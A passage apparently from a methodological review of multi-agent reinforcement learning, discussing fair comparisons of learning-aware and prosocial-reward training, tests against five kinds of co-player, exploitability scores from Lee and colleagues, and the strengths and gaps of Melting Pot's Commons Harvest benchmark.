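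When the co-player is a naive learner, the total is 2 for selfish naive training, 5 for summed rewards alone, 5.5 for learning-awareness alone and 6 for both. Learning-awareness adds 3.5 points if the reward is selfish, but only 1 if the agent already trains on summed rewards. Summed rewards add 3 points to naive training, but only 0.5 to learning-aware training. A paper that compares either route only with selfish naive training would therefore report a gain several times larger than someone already using the other route would get.

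The two routes can also depend on each other. In the ShapeLLM experiment, changing one player's payoff made no difference with two naive learners but turned a shaper's exploitation into cooperation. A single comparison with a selfish baseline would not have shown this.

In a fair comparison, all four kinds of agent have the same network, memory, basic algorithm, and number of practice games and tuning attempts. The basic algorithm can matter as much as the reward. In Duque and colleagues' Commons Harvest test, prosocial PPO, which was trained on summed rewards, scored 0.39, while selfish PPO scored 0.94. Prosocial versions of two older algorithms scored 0.94 and 0.52; one did better than its selfish counterpart and the other did worse. A reader who saw only the PPO results would conclude that prosocial rewards are harmful in this game.

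The methods being compared should also have the same information. If learning-aware training uses the co-player's rewards, agents trained with other methods should have access to them too, as when Duque and colleagues made item values public in the negotiation game. If this would change the game too much, researchers can instead remove the extra information from the methods that use it and report how much performance drops.

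### Five kinds of co-player

Each of the four agents should then face at least five kinds of co-player, and researchers should report both players' extrinsic rewards every time.

- Copies show whether a method works when everyone adopts it.
- Agents from separate training runs of the same method show whether cooperation depends on shared habits.
- Naive learners show whether the agent can steer a co-player, and at whose expense. They should learn at several speeds, including some that the agent did not train against.
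- Defectors show what the agent loses when cooperation is impossible.
- A trained exploiter, which learns against a frozen copy of the agent, searches for weaknesses that the other four would miss.

The last of these needs a careful choice of score. Lee and colleagues define exploitability as what a trained exploiter earns against an agent, minus what a reference strategy (tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma) earns against it. With long-run payoffs in the running example, an agent that always cooperates has an exploitability of 5 − 3 = 2, while always defecting and k = 1 both have an exploitability of zero.

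For k = 0.5, however, the score is 0.5. The exploiter can get at most 1.5, by always cooperating, while tit-for-tat ends up in mutual defection and gets 1. By this measure, the agent is exploitable, although it earns 4 from an exploiter that always cooperates. The exploiter's reward is enough in a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but results for a mixed-motive game also have to include the agent's own reward.

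Scoring zero does not make an agent good either, since an agent that always defects also scores zero. The exploiter test is useful only alongside the tests with copies and learners, where that agent does badly.

The exploiter should also have as much training as the agent it faces, because a weak exploiter makes any agent look safe. Agents that keep learning after deployment would need a second version of the test, in which the exploiter plays against the learning agent instead of a frozen copy. Lee and colleagues did this for DUOS by training exploiters over whole lifetimes.

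### What Melting Pot already provides

Some of this already exists in Melting Pot, a public suite of multi-agent games that Duque and colleagues used for Commons Harvest. Everyone who uses the suite gets the same game rules, which avoids the confusion over versions of the Coin Game. The suite also tests agents with co-players they did not train with, such as the two greedy agents in Commons Harvest.

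A random agent and a greedy agent trained for a billion steps set the two fixed points of the scoring scale, so a new entrant can't change the other agents' scores the way Shaper did in Lee and colleagues' tournament.

The score counts what the five copies of the trained agent earn, but not what the two greedy agents earn. This is reasonable for measuring how well the copies cope with outsiders, but it doesn't show whether they grow more apples or merely keep the outsiders away from the apples. Advantage Alignment's patch-guarding agents did some of both.

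The greedy agents also don't learn during the test, so the test can't show whether an agent would make them more cooperative or whether they could eventually learn to exploit it. Agents can also take the same test with unequal preparation. Duque and colleagues trained Advantage Alignment in groups of five current copies and two earlier versions, the same split as in the test, which may have helped prepare the agents for it. A suite like this could cover most of the missing cases by adding naive learners and trained exploiters as co-players, and by reporting the rewards of all seven players and the number of games each agent played before the test.
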